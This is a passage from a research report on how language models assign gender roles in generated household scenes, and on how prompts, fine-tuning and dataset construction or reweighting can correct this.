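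This reply works when researchers use the families as evidence about the world. It doesn't justify stereotypes in a bedtime story, which isn't meant as evidence about real families. The objection has little force against a table of electricity use that no person will read. The choice is harder when a dataset might be reused for another purpose. For example, a research group might publish realistic families for policy studies, and a company might then use them to train a story-writing model. The group could reduce that risk by stating which target it chose and why.

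Matching generated families to real ones also requires choosing which year's families to match. American couples split housework more evenly than they did twenty years ago, so a dataset that matched figures from that time would now be too traditional even for someone who cared only about accuracy.

### Energy and travel

Matching is also the best target for estimating today's demand for electricity or transport, although the benefit depends on the families' schedules. Suppose that in 10,000 homes the mother gets home at 5:30 and the father at 6:30, and whichever parent cooks turns on the oven on arrival. If mothers cook in 65% of homes, 6,500 ovens come on at 5:30. In a simulation that splits cooking equally, only 5,000 come on then, so 1,500 come on an hour late. If both parents got home at the same time, the equal split would cause no error.

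Travel models are probably more sensitive to family roles, because collecting a child from school changes where a parent goes as well as when. Splitting these pickups equally between parents could put some of them on the father's route home when the mother makes them.

Today's families may be a poor guide for a forecast of 2045, so a planner could run the model with several possible divisions of work and see whether the results change much. The energy and travel generators described earlier did not come with such a test, so the size of the error in practice is unknown.

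### Training a household robot

For robots, the strongest case is for covering many kinds of family, because a robot has to work for whichever family buys it. By the figures in the first table, a robot that failed only in homes where a grandparent or teenager does the cooking would succeed in 95% of the matched households and 75% of the evenly covered ones, so even coverage would make the problem much harder to overlook.

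*Responsible Personalisation* (2026), a paper on robots that adapt to their users, similarly recommends data from people of different ages, genders, cultures and economic backgrounds, followed by regular audits. The advice is based on known problems with biased data, and the paper does not test robots trained on stereotyped families.

No such test seems to exist for robots or for programs that recognise household activities. The harm is plausible, but it might be small in some systems, since an oven sensor, for example, gives the same reading whoever opens the door. The risk is greater if a system can tell people apart by their voice, height or appearance, because it could learn that people with deeper voices never ask for recipes. The closest evidence is the 2017 research on photographs, in which a program exaggerated an imbalance in its training pictures.

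Researchers could train two copies of the same program, one on homes where mothers do 90% of the cooking and the other on homes with an even split, then test both in real homes where fathers cook. If the first copy made more mistakes, the skewed training data would be the likely cause.

### Writing for children

Finkley and colleagues point out that people already use models to write children's books. The case for realistic proportions is weakest there. In *Representations of Gender and Sexuality in Youth Media*, Aubrey, Maas and colleagues (2025) recommend that producers aim for equal numbers of male and female characters and make both less stereotyped. They found that films and television for young people typically have 1.5 to 2 male characters for every female one. They also say that characters who defy stereotypes are more often girls than boys or men, which suggests that a father doing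 the laundry would add more variety than another adventurous girl.

Some of these patterns have lasted a long time. In *Syntactic and Semantic Gender Biases in the Language on Children's Television*, Vial, Zuo and colleagues (2025) analysed scripts from 98 programmes made between 1960 and 2018. Words for men and boys appeared more often than words for women and girls in the role of the person acting rather than the person acted on. This difference remained stable throughout the period.

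Experiments show that stories can affect children's stereotypes, at least briefly. *Exposure to stereotype-relevant stories shapes children's implicit gender stereotypes* (Block, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) describes a study of 336 children aged 6 to 11. Some heard two short stories about boys who liked maths and girls who liked reading, some heard the same stories with the genders reversed, and others heard stories about swimming and tennis. The children then sorted pictures and words, and their speed and accuracy showed how strongly they associated maths with boys.

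That association was stronger after the stereotyped stories than after the reversed stories or the sports stories. The comparison with the sports stories is less reliable because the researchers recruited that group later instead of assigning children to it at random. The stories had no statistically significant effect on how strongly children associated maths with themselves.

There is less evidence about household tasks. *Do storybooks really break children's gender stereotypes?* (Abad and Pruden, 2013) describes a study of first-graders whose school reading books were either stereotyped or balanced. Those given balanced books considered more activities, such as baking a cake, suitable for both boys and girls. In another study, Zimbabwean girls read about women with non-traditional careers, and over 73% changed their career plans, but they still believed that some jobs around the house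 were only for men or only for women. A story about a female engineer may therefore do little to change what a child thinks about cooking. A children's author who cares about roles at home should probably show characters in non-traditional ones.

Abad and Pruden knew of no study that had tested for lasting change, and in one experiment with preschoolers the effect had disappeared a week later. This research reasonably supports the claim that stereotyped stories can influence children, but none of it used stories written by a language model, and nobody appears to have tested whether families in generated stories do too.

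### People who write with a biased assistant

The most direct evidence that a model's stereotypes can spread comes from students' writing. For *Contaminated Collaboration*, Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues had 123 university students write a career plan for a person described in a short biography. The biographies came in pairs that differed only in the person's name and pronouns. Some students wrote alone, some used an assistant that the researchers had told to avoid stereotypes, and others used one told to follow stereotypes. Both assistants ran on Llama 3.3, a 2024 model.

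The researchers measured what percentage of sentences described independent, ambitious or goal-directed behaviour, and whether the recommended career matched the stereotype for the person's gender.

| Help with writing | Goal-directed sentences, essays about men | Goal-directed sentences, essays about women | Careers matching the stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 63% | 45% |
| Neutral assistant | 68% | 64% | 39% |
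| Biased assistant | 72% | 48% | 71% |

The biased assistant mainly changed the essays about women. None of the 42 students who used it reported unusual suggestions, and they rated its influence on their career recommendations slightly lower than students with the neutral assistant did (3.5 versus 3.7 out of 5).

This is good evidence that a strongly biased assistant can change what people write without their noticing. It is weaker evidence about ordinary use, because one assistant had instructions to stereotype and the other had instructions not to. The researchers suggest that students may "internalize" the stereotypes, but they didn't measure the students' beliefs. The essays were about careers, and no comparable experiment seems to have tested stories about family chores.

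Other experiments have produced mixed results on whether biased output changes people's own judgements. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025) asked 782 people to choose character traits for strangers in photographs. Stereotyped recommendations made their choices more stereotyped than before. But in *Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans' Implicit Bias*, Sim, Brigham and colleagues (2025) found that seeing stereotyped pictures did not increase people's automatic association of brilliance with men. The results may differ because Allan's participants had the advice in front of them when they chose, whereas Sim's took a separate test afterwards, and people may follow a biased suggestion without coming to believe it.

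### Going past equal

A children's publisher might choose a fourth target, in which fathers do most of the cooking, to counteract what children see elsewhere. This wouldn't be overcorrection, because the imbalance would be intended. Sim and colleagues' experiments provide some evidence that it could work, since pictures that reversed the usual stereotype reduced the association between brilliance and men. But fewer than 5% of participants preferred such pictures, and most wanted either realistic or more balanced ones.

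People can also react against reversed stereotypes. In *Writing with AI Can Reduce Gender Bias in Hiring Evaluations* (Liu, Lee and Bai, 2026), 672 people evaluated two job candidates, Jennifer and John, with the help of suggested phrases. When the suggestions gave Jennifer stereotypically male traits, people rated her as more competent and offered her a higher salary, but were less willing to work with her. Readers might similarly admire a father who runs the household but like him less, though nobody seems to have tested this.

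Writers may also undo the effect. In *When Stereotypes GTG*, a study with 414 participants, Baumler and Daumé (2024) gave people word suggestions like those on a phone while they wrote short stories. In some scenarios, suggestions that went against stereotypes led to more stories that did the same. But writers rejected those suggestions more often than stereotyped ones, and stories that defied the stereotype did not outnumber those that followed it in any scenario. So even if a writing tool suggests fathers cooking as often as mothers, people using it may still write books in which the mother usually cooks.

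## Do instructions, self-review and fine-tuning correct the bias?

If a model's household scenarios show mothers cooking too often, a company could try to correct this by adding an instruction to the prompt, having the model review its own draft, or training the model further. No study appears to have tested these fixes on full household scenarios. The evidence comes from scripts, stories, short task assignments and one-word answers, and much of it concerns models released in 2024 or earlier.

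### Adding a sentence to the prompt

Kazemi and colleagues repeated their script experiment on all eight models with three extra instructions. They then checked how well the main characters' genders matched their survey of local opinion.

| Instruction | Result |
|---|---|
| "include diverse and balanced representation across genders" | Seven models overshot towards women. GPT-5.1's correlation with local opinion fell from 0.45 to −0.22. |
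| "do not default to a male protagonist" | The same seven overshot. GPT-5.1's correlation fell to −0.09. |
| "match the actual demographics of people performing the role in the country named" | No overshoot, but no reliable gain. Correlations changed by between −0.19 and +0.01. |

The exception was UlizaLlama3, the model trained on conversations with mothers. It also had the largest improvement in the experiment, at only 0.02.

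The overshoot makes sense because a script with one main character can't be balanced on its own. The easiest way to follow either of the first two instructions is to make that character a woman, and a model that does this in every script will produce mostly female main characters.

A low sampling temperature probably made the swing larger. The team generated its scripts at 0.3, which makes the more likely option even more likely. If an instruction raised the underlying probability of a female lead from 40% to 60%, the share of scripts with a female lead would rise from 21% to 79%.

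If every role had moved towards women by the same amount, the correlation wouldn't have changed. A negative correlation means that women now appeared slightly more often in the roles that local people associate with men than in those they associate with women. That is a failure if the aim is to match local opinion. But a model that cast women in half of the scripts for every role would have a correlation of about zero, so for a publisher who wants equal numbers, the overshoot matters more than the correlation.

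Kazemi and colleagues also point out that they didn't test an instruction unrelated to gender, so some of the change may come from adding any sentence to the prompt.

Telling a model to avoid stereotypes can remove the most obvious ones but leave others in place. Luca, Beneduce and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Wears Prada*, had five models guess the gender of 3,449 Americans from their Amazon purchases, with and without such an instruction. The instruction removed kitchen items such as cooktops and dinnerware from the ten products that Google's Gemma 3 linked most strongly with women, but left the link between computer processors and men as strong as before. The models also gave no answer for 2% to 7% of shoppers. A family scene written under the same instruction might no longer show the mother cooking but still have the father fix the computer.

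### Why an instruction can't set a proportion

Suppose the company put "the father cooks in 35% of families" in each of its 400 prompts. Each request produces one family, in which the father either cooks or doesn't. The model has no access to the other 399 families, so it could follow the instruction only by choosing at random, with a 35% chance that the father cooks.

Models are bad at matching a requested percentage across separate requests. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to choose between two options, with a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of B. It chose A in all 200 requests. When they swapped the percentages, it chose B every time. If models choose between parents in the same way, asking for mothers to cook in 55% of families could produce a dataset where mothers nearly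 always cook, and asking for 45% could produce one where they almost never do.

Higher temperatures don't solve the problem. For some targets, the score of GPT-4o's favourite answer was 14 points above that of the runner-up. Temperature divides this gap, so the setting that would produce a 70/30 split is

T = 14 / ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 17

and OpenAI's service allows a maximum of 2.

Having the model draw a random number first doesn't work either, because the number isn't random. GPT-4o gave 42 in 78% of requests for a number between 1 and 100. When told not to pick 42, it gave 37 in 52% of requests. Jang and colleagues tried seven corrections to the prompt, including feedback on past answers and step-by-step reasoning. The average error, which for two options is the gap between the intended and actual share, stayed between 0.43 and 0.52. A model that can run code could draw a proper random number,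 but Jang and colleagues didn't test that.

Answers also vary little when a model is given a persona. Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o each combination of persona and survey question 50 times, and for 57% of the combinations it gave the same answer every time. A persona called Laura would probably express the same views on housework in every run, even if real women like her disagree with one another.

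### Asking for many families at once

Two of Jang and colleagues' prompts did reduce the average error, each to 0.03. One had the model give a whole list of choices in a single answer, and the other had it state the probability of each option. When a model writes a list, its earlier choices are part of its input, so it can keep the proportions right.

A household generator could use this by first asking the model to list who cooks in each of 100 families, then writing each evening from one line of the list. The cook is then already set when the model writes the scene. The result might be less exact than in the experiment, which used simple options rather than families. An ordinary program could also make the list instead of the model.

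A related technique, verbalized sampling, asks for several full responses at once, each with an estimate of its probability. *Gacha Decoding* (2026) includes a version of the prompt that tells the model to sample its responses "from the full distribution". The estimates may add little. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), GPT-4o covered 93% of the possible answers to simple questions when asked only for up to 100 answers, and 87% when it also had to give probabilities. A small Llama model covered 92% without probabilities and 94% with them. These tests measured variety in general, not gender.

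*Gacha Decoding* also describes a method in which the model writes a short plan at a temperature of 1.2 and then expands it at the normal temperature. This would make the plans more varied but would do little to reduce a strong stereotype. If mothers cooked in 88% of plans at a temperature of 1, they would still cook in 84% at 1.2.

### Having the model review its own work

Borah and Mihalcea tested self-review in 2024, in the experiment where characters discuss who does which task. After proposing a division of tasks, each character received a definition of implicit bias and had to criticise and revise its proposal. One version of the prompt added six examples, three biased and three fair. The discussion then continued as before.

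The review prompt also described the right answer, which was to assign the stereotypically male tasks to one man and one woman, and the stereotypically female tasks likewise. The researchers count exactly this split as neutral, so the experiment partly tested whether models could follow a precise instruction rather than detect their own bias. The instruction was also easier to follow than "be balanced", because a scene with two men and two women can be balanced on its own, unlike a family with one cook.

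Self-review lowered the scores of GPT-3.5 Turbo and Mistral 7B. GPT-4 overcorrected, and its score became negative, meaning that it gave male tasks to women and female tasks to men more often than the reverse. It did so despite revising its first proposals less than the other two models. Its self-correction rate, which measures how far individual characters' bias fell right after the review, was 0.2 to 0.3, compared with at least 0.5 for the others.

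A later study, *From Individuals to Interactions* (Xu and Wang, 2025), used stories instead of task lists. It gave six models 1,440 prompts, each with a picture and a request for a story about a man and a woman, such as a couple or two teammates. It compared two fixes. One was an instruction to write balanced characters. In the other, a second model reviewed the story for fairness and suggested changes, and the first model rewrote it until it passed the review.

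The table shows some of the gaps between female and male characters. Each row has its own scale, and zero would mean no gap. The figure was larger for female characters in every row.

| Measure and model | No fix | Instruction | Critique and rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm personality words, GPT-4o | 3.9 | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| Higher social status, GPT-4o | 13.1 | 7.2 | 9.1 |
| Words about emotions, Qwen2.5 7B | 3.0 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
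| Being the main character, Phi-4 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 |

Xu and Wang conclude that the instruction and rewriting both reduced the personality and main-character gaps in all six models, but the first and last rows of the table contain exceptions. Rewriting cost more than the instruction and wasn't consistently better. None of their eight measures covers chores, so a story could improve on all of them and still give the chores to the woman.

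### Fine-tuning on fair examples

Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on selected examples. Borah and Mihalcea wrote two versions of each of their 111 scenarios, one with a stereotyped division of tasks and one with a mixed division. GPT-4 added a short explanation of why each version was biased or fair. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Mistral 7B on either all 222 examples or only the fair half. They couldn't fine-tune GPT-4 at the time.

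The training examples taught the models to judge an existing division of tasks, not to divide tasks themselves. A model's ability to recognise a stereotype is a poor guide to whether it will write one. When Mistral was trained only on fair examples, its accuracy at spotting bias fell from 59% to 33%, because it learned to call almost everything fair. Yet this version assigned tasks more evenly than the one trained on the full set.

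The best result came from combining fine-tuning with self-review guided by examples. On 32 new scenarios, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.01 with this combination, where 0 is neutral, and Mistral scored 0.16. The scenarios were about the media and about planning and development, so the results show that the training carried over to unfamiliar subjects, but not that it would work for families.

A score near zero can also result from errors that cancel out. A model that gave women all the kitchen work in 50 scenarios and men all of it in the other 50 would score 0, the same as a model that divided the work evenly in every scenario. Borah and Mihalcea point this out and say it didn't happen in their experiments. Anyone who reuses the score should still report the percentages of stereotyped, neutral and reversed divisions with it.

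Zero is also the wrong goal for a dataset meant to match real families, because an even split would overshoot that target.

### Training a model to hit a target

In a more recent experiment, Jiang, Keleg and colleagues (2026) tried to make models produce a chosen proportion of men and women (*Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning*). They sent four small open models from 2024 about 100 separate requests for each of 39 British and American jobs. Some requests were only for the worker's gender, and others were for a story about a day in the worker's life.

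They compared several methods:

- They stated the target percentages in the prompt.
- They fine-tuned the models on examples in the right proportions.
- They used preference training, which shows a model pairs of better and worse answers.
- They added two new tokens to the model's vocabulary, one for each gender, and trained it to begin its answers with them in the right proportions. The rest of the answer was supposed to follow from the token.

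The table shows the average error for American jobs when the target was half men and half women. An error of 0.50 means that every job had workers of only one gender.

| Method | Short answers, Qwen2.5 7B | Short answers, Llama 3.1 8B | Stories, Qwen2.5 7B | Stories, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Target in the prompt | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Fine-tuning on examples | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
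| Preference training | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Gender tokens | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.37 |

Fine-tuning and gender tokens nearly eliminated the error in short answers, but no method worked well in stories. The stories about a typical job were about 88% one gender (an error of 0.38), and the best method only reduced this to 85%. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a model's own associations are harder to override in longer text. Household scenarios are much more like the stories, so success on short answers is weak evidence that a method would change who cooks in a generated household.

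Telling the models to follow real-world statistics did even worse. When the target was the real workforce, it increased the error in all four models' stories. For Llama 3.1 8B, the error rose from 0.23 to 0.45 on American jobs. Kazemi and colleagues' realism instruction was only ineffective, but neither result gives much reason to expect that telling a model to "match real American families" would produce realistic role shares.

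According to Jiang and colleagues, preference training failed because it pushes a model towards a single best answer. Jang and colleagues' results for another open model, OLMo 2, fit this explanation. Its average error in random choices was 0.24 before any training to follow instructions, and rose to 0.32, 0.41 and 0.44 at three later stages.

Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, changed what the training rewards. Their method has the model answer the same prompt many times and gives each answer the reward

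2 × (target share of that answer − its share among the other answers)

Suppose the target is for mothers to cook in 65% of scenes and fathers in the other 35%, and a model writes 11 scenes, nine with the mother cooking and two with the father. Each scene where the mother cooks is compared with the other ten, eight of which also show the mother cooking, so its reward is 2 × (0.65 − 0.80), or −0.3. For each scene where the father cooks, only one of the other ten does the same, so its reward is 2 × (0.35 − 0.10), or +0.5. The model learns to write more scenes where the father cooks, until they make up about 35% of the total.

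Arabi and colleagues tested this training on Qwen2.5 1.5B, a very small 2024 model. For a coin that should land on heads 0.5% of the time, the untrained model gave heads a probability of 68%, and training reduced this to 4%. The best method without training removed only 19% of the original error. The improvement also carried over to types of distribution that the model hadn't seen in training. But the tests used short answers, such as coin flips and numbers. Jiang and colleagues' methods failed on stories, and this one could too.

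Training a model to write more varied stories is a different goal from correcting stereotyped family roles. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) rewards good answers that are also unusual. With some settings, the resulting stories had a wider vocabulary with little loss of quality. The tests didn't count male and female characters, and stories can vary in other ways while the same family member always does the cooking.

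### Changing the model's internal state

Activation steering changes a model while it is running, without retraining it. Researchers find a direction in the model's internal numbers that corresponds to a concept such as gender, then add or subtract some of it as the model processes text. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) uses steering to test whether gender affects a model's decisions. It finds the direction from sentences that ChatGPT wrote about gender stereotypes and traits, then applies it at 11 strengths, from −1 to 1. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025) report in *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes* that steering can also reduce gender bias in a model's predictions.

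No one seems to have tried steering on family scenes, and there are reasons to doubt it would work. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models* (2026), which examines search programs, warns that the parts carrying information about gender also help match search terms, so steering could disturb both. In the bedtime story experiment, swapping a small model's internal information about the child's gender had no reliable effect on the story's tone. Steering could also interfere with tracking who the mother is, which a family scene requires. Even if steering did change who cooks, the company would have to find the right strength by trial and error, and a strength that worked for cooking might overcorrect who does repairs.

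### Cost, access and known failures

Instructions and self-review can be used with any model, including those available only through a provider's website or programming interface. Ordinary fine-tuning is sometimes possible that way too. Borah and Mihalcea, for example, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through Microsoft's cloud service. Gender tokens, rewards for rare answers and activation steering require a copy of the model itself, which is not available for most of the strongest models.

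| Fix | Access needed | Cost | Known failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| General instruction, such as "be balanced" | Any model | One extra sentence | Overshot towards women in seven of eight models |
| Stating a percentage in separate requests | Any model | One extra sentence | GPT-4o gave one answer every time |
| Planning many families in one request | Any model | One extra request for each batch | Worked for simple choices, untested on families |
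| Self-review or critique | Any model | At least one extra request per scene | GPT-4 reversed the stereotype, and some gaps in stories widened |
| Fine-tuning on examples | A copy of the model or a provider's tuning service | 222 examples in one study, thousands in another | Nearly fixed short answers but not stories |
| Preference training | A copy of the model or a provider's tuning service | Pairs of better and worse answers | Produced only one gender per job in short answers |
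| Gender tokens | A copy of the model | Training data for each target | Didn't control gender in stories |
| Rewarding answers that are too rare | A copy of the model | One to three hours on a graphics processor for a very small model | Untested on stories |
| Activation steering | A copy of the model | Little computing, but repeated testing to find the right strength | May change more than gender, untested on family scenes |

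## How can a dataset be built or repaired to have the intended roles?

Most attempts to change how models assign roles left the models' stories nearly as lopsided as before. A dataset's maker can avoid that problem by having an ordinary program choose who cooks and asking the model only to describe the evening. If the dataset already exists, the maker can swap, discard or reweight scenes. No study appears to have tested these methods on full household scenarios, so the evidence comes from generated personas, robot scenarios and simulated surveys.

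### Choosing the cook before the model writes

Greco, Mulepati and colleagues (2026), in *NeMo Data Designer*, describe an open-source tool from NVIDIA that works this way. The user lists the columns of a dataset, and the program fills some of them at random, using probabilities that the user sets, before a model writes the rest. The user doesn't need to tell the model to "be diverse", because every prompt describes a different situation. A program for family evenings might look like this:

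```
for each household:
    members = draw(household_types)
    ages    = draw(ages, given members)
    jobs    = draw(jobs, given members and ages)
    home    = draw(arrival_times, given jobs)
    cook    = draw(target_table, given jobs and home)
    repeat up to 5 times:
        scene = model("Describe this evening", members, ages, jobs, home, cook)
        if scene agrees with the facts: save it and stop
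```

The company with 400 generated evenings wants mothers to cook in 65% of them. Its target table could depend on which parent gets home first (all figures are invented):

| Who gets home first | Share of households | Mother cooks |
|---|---|---|
| The mother | 50% | 80% |
| The father | 30% | 40% |
| Both at the same time | 20% | 65% |

Together, the three rows have the mother cooking in 65% of households. If the program draws each household's cook at random, the share across 400 households will usually fall between 60% and 70%. To get exactly 65%, the program can fix the number of households in each row where the mother cooks, then choose those households at random. She cooks in 160 of the 200 households where she gets home first, 48 of the 120 where the father does, and 52 of the other 80, which makes 260 out of 400.

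The program keeps count of the roles, so a prompt can specify that Daniel cooks dinner instead of giving a percentage. A similar method kept mothers and fathers balanced in TinyDialogues.

The program controls only what is in its tables. If it sets only who cooks, the model still fills in who clears up and who puts the children to bed, and it may give both jobs to Laura on the nights when Daniel cooks.

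### Keeping a family consistent

The program draws arrival times before it chooses the cook because the two are related. If it ignored arrival times and gave every mother a 65% chance of cooking, the overall share of mothers who cook would still be right. But the parent who got home later would cook in 37% of households instead of 22%, which would make many dinners late.

In *Marginal Alignment Does Not Guarantee Joint-Distribution Fidelity*, Bae (2026) found this kind of error in Nemotron-Personas-Korea, a dataset of a million fictional Korean adults published by NVIDIA. According to its documentation, sex, income, education and field of study affect a person's occupation independently, with no interactions. The distributions of age, sex and province each match official figures closely, but women's share of male-dominated occupational groups is 2.1 to 3.0 times the official figure. The share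 of graduates working as machine operators differs between engineering and humanities graduates by only 1.0 percentage point in the dataset, compared with 14.8 in a survey of real graduates.

Bae points out that the extra women could look like a deliberate attempt to counter stereotypes, and that the totals alone can't show whether they were. The same would be true of a family dataset in which unusually many fathers cook.

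One way to avoid such errors is to start from the household. *ProfileFoundry* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2026) generates fictional people for testing how AI systems handle personal information. It first draws a household type, such as a couple without children (26.5% of its American households), and creates a place for each member. It then fills in ages, education and jobs under rules that keep the members compatible. Spouses are close in age, siblings are at least three years apart where possible, and nobody has a bachelor's degree before 21.

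ProfileFoundry would need changes before it could supply families for evening scenes. Its "children" are adults living with their parents, normally aged 18 to 28. It also assigns occupations and salaries without regard to sex, so a user who wanted realistic jobs for mothers and fathers would have to add that dependence. Families with younger children would need further rules, for example that a parent who works in an office until five can't collect a child from school at three.

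Drawing one fact at a time may not be enough when many totals have to be right at once. *Exact Synthetic Populations for Scalable Societal and Market Modeling* (2025) uses constraint programming to find a whole population in which each person's details are compatible with one another and the totals match official statistics. The method needs no records of real individuals and works for thousands of people.

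Finding figures for the tables may be the harder problem, since the American Time Use Survey never interviews both partners. In their study of remote work, Di Filippo and colleagues assumed that the husbands and wives who kept diaries were typical of those who didn't. That assumption is reasonable for averages, but figures on how couples divide their work have to come from surveys that cover both partners, like the Italian one.

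### How much of the family to describe

Giving a model more facts about a family doesn't guarantee that it will use them correctly. *Robot Values* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) introduces RobotValues, a set of 8,707 images of household situations in which a robot has to choose between actions, such as mopping up a spill and comforting a crying woman. The people come from the World Values Survey, an international survey that describes each respondent in detail but doesn't list everyone in the household.

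The researchers first generated a full list of household members for each respondent and included it in the prompt. In pilot runs, the model often added another member or changed someone's age, so they switched to describing one respondent and letting the model fill in the rest of the household. One prompt describes a married 53-year-old woman in a Libyan city who works part time, has an unemployed husband and lives with a parent-in-law.

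This suited RobotValues, which needed varied and natural scenes. It would suit the company less well, because the model would again decide who else was at home and what they did. As a compromise, the prompt could list only the people in the scene and the few facts that matter that evening. Han and colleagues don't report how often the full lists failed, so we can't easily tell how much a shorter list would help.

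Each finished scene has to be checked against the facts it was meant to follow. If the scene is wrong, the program should try again with the same family and the same cook, because moving on to a new family could bring the stereotype back. For example, suppose 95% of scenes with a mother cooking pass the check, but only 70% of those with a father cooking do, because the model often makes the mother the cook instead. If the program replaced each failed scene with one about a new family, the share of scenes with a mother cooking would rise from the planned 65% to about 72%.

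Filters can remove many scenes, which may change the mix of roles. Han and colleagues began with 16,000 scenarios and kept 54.4%. Greco and colleagues recommend comparing the accepted records with the intended mix. This is easy if the program saved who was meant to cook in each scene in a separate column.

### Why the program should choose the people too

If the model invents the family members, the dataset will reflect the kinds of people that model tends to generate. *The Personality Trap* gave models only the answers to a personality test and asked them to describe someone who might have given those answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-3.5 produced more women than men, while two Llama models produced more men. GPT-4o made 29% of its people non-binary. The average age was between 28 and 32, which is young for the parent of a teenager. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, but their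 differences suggest that switching models could change who appears in the generated households.

A job title can also determine gender almost completely. When van der Linden and colleagues had four models invent workers, DeepSeek's and Mistral's gave every worker in the typical occupation the same gender. All four made most chefs women, although women are 23% of American chefs. A program that draws a parent's job but lets the model choose the parent's gender could therefore produce a set of families very different from the one its designer planned.

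Starting from real people avoids those errors but doesn't guarantee that what the model then generates will be accurate. In *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) gave two small open models the profiles of real Americans from the World Values Survey. They compared the models' answers with those people's answers in more than 70,000 cases. Adding the profiles didn't clearly improve the match overall and often made it worse. The largest errors were mostly in a few questions and in groups with few respondents.

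The test was about opinions, and one of the models dates from 2023. Still, its result fits Li and colleagues' finding that simulated opinions drifted further from reality as models wrote more of each persona. A real respondent's age and job are a good basis for a household, but they don't make the model's guess about who does the ironing reliable.

### Repairing the 400 evenings

The company may not want to start again. In its existing dataset, the mother cooks in 352 evenings and the father in 48. There are at least four ways to reach 65%:

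| Repair | What the company does | What it has afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Discard | Keeps all 48 evenings where the father cooks and a random 89 of the others | 137 evenings |
| Add | Has the model write 142 more evenings in which the father cooks | 542 evenings |
| Swap | Exchanges the parents in a random 92 of the evenings where the mother cooks | 400 evenings |
| Reweight | Counts some evenings more than others | 400 evenings, worth about 266 |

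Discarding is simple but loses two-thirds of the data, while reweighting keeps all of it. Each evening's weight is the target share divided by the current share. This gives 0.65 / 0.88 = 0.74 when the mother cooks and 0.35 / 0.12 = 2.92 when the father does. The weighted total is still 400, with mothers cooking in 260.

Unequal weights make estimates less precise, because much of the result now depends on 48 evenings. Song and Hong (2026), in *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data*, use a standard formula for the effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights:

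400² / (352 × 0.74² + 48 × 2.92²) ≈ 266

The 400 weighted evenings are therefore about as informative as 266 unweighted ones, and margins of error grow by more than a fifth.

Song and Hong reweighted the Korean personas by sex, age group and province. Their weights ranged only from 0.87 to 1.24, so they lost almost no precision. They note that South Korea's rules for election polls allow weights between 0.7 and 1.5 for these characteristics. The company's weight of 2.92 is nearly twice that maximum, which is a good reason to write more evenings with fathers cooking rather than reweight the existing ones.

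Most datasets have more than one task to correct. If the company has a target for every combination, such as the mother cooking while the father does repairs, it can calculate a weight for each. If it knows only the total for each task, it can use raking, which adjusts the weights to match the cooking total and then the repairs total. The second adjustment shifts the cooking total slightly, so raking repeats both steps until both totals fit. For the Korean personas, raking reduced the largest possible error in any subgroup's share from 1.81 percentage points to 0.73. The remaining error came from combinations that the separate totals don't control.

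Reweighting cannot fix a category with nobody in it. If no fathers iron in the dataset, the weighted share of fathers who iron is zero whatever the weights.

Weights also leave the text unchanged, so anyone who forgets them when training a model on the evenings will train it on the original 88%. Using the weights makes the oddities of 48 scenes more prominent. If 12 of the fathers burn dinner and none of the mothers do, weighting raises burnt dinners from 3% of the dataset to almost 9%.

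### What swapping leaves behind

Swapping seems the most attractive repair because the company keeps all 400 evenings and needs no weights. The company could swap the parents' names throughout the scene, or swap only their tasks.

Swapping the parents' names gives each parent all of the other's traits. Daniel now does Laura's cooking, but he also has her job, her arrival time and her gentle way of speaking. Laura does the repairs and is as silent as he was. The dataset gains some warm fathers, but the person who cooks is still the warm one in every family. The children don't change either, so Emma still lays the table while Max plays a video game.

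Simply replacing gendered words also causes mistakes. "Her" can become "his" or "him", depending on the sentence, and a scene that mentions a beard or a pregnancy may stop making sense.

Swapping only the tasks leaves the tone unchanged, so Daniel cooks without a word. A model asked to rewrite the scene might smooth the language but treat the new arrangement as an exception, with Daniel giving Laura "a night off". The role share for cooking would be correct, but the story would still imply that cooking was Laura's job.

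Earlier research cited by Van der Linden and colleagues gives some reason to expect this, because models' associations between gender and occupation persisted after the demographic labels were balanced. The company can check its own scenes by comparing evenings where fathers cook with evenings where mothers do. It could count how often the text in each group calls the cooking "help" or a treat, how often the cook speaks, and how often dinner goes wrong.

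Instead of replacing evenings, the company could keep every original and add a swapped copy. The resulting 800 evenings would be split exactly evenly, which suits a publisher who wants equal numbers but overshoots the 65% target. They wouldn't be 800 different stories, though. If the company later trains a program on part of the data and tests it on the rest, each original and its copy should stay in the same part, or the test will include scenes nearly identical to ones used in training.

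### Correcting an estimate with real answers

Sometimes the user needs a statistic rather than a set of simulated families. For example, a planner who wants to know how often mothers cook can use a small survey of real people to correct a simulated estimate.

*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on questions about diet, living standards and the US Supreme Court. For example, a planner might simulate 10,000 homes and find that the mother cooks in 88% of them. The planner would then survey 100 real homes and simulate those same homes. If mothers cook in 66 of the real homes and 87 of the simulated ones, the simulation is 21 points too high. Subtracting 21 from 88 gives a corrected estimate of 67%.

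The general formula includes a number, λ, that controls how much the estimate relies on the simulation:

estimate = λ × average of all simulated answers + average of (real answer − λ × simulated answer) in the surveyed homes

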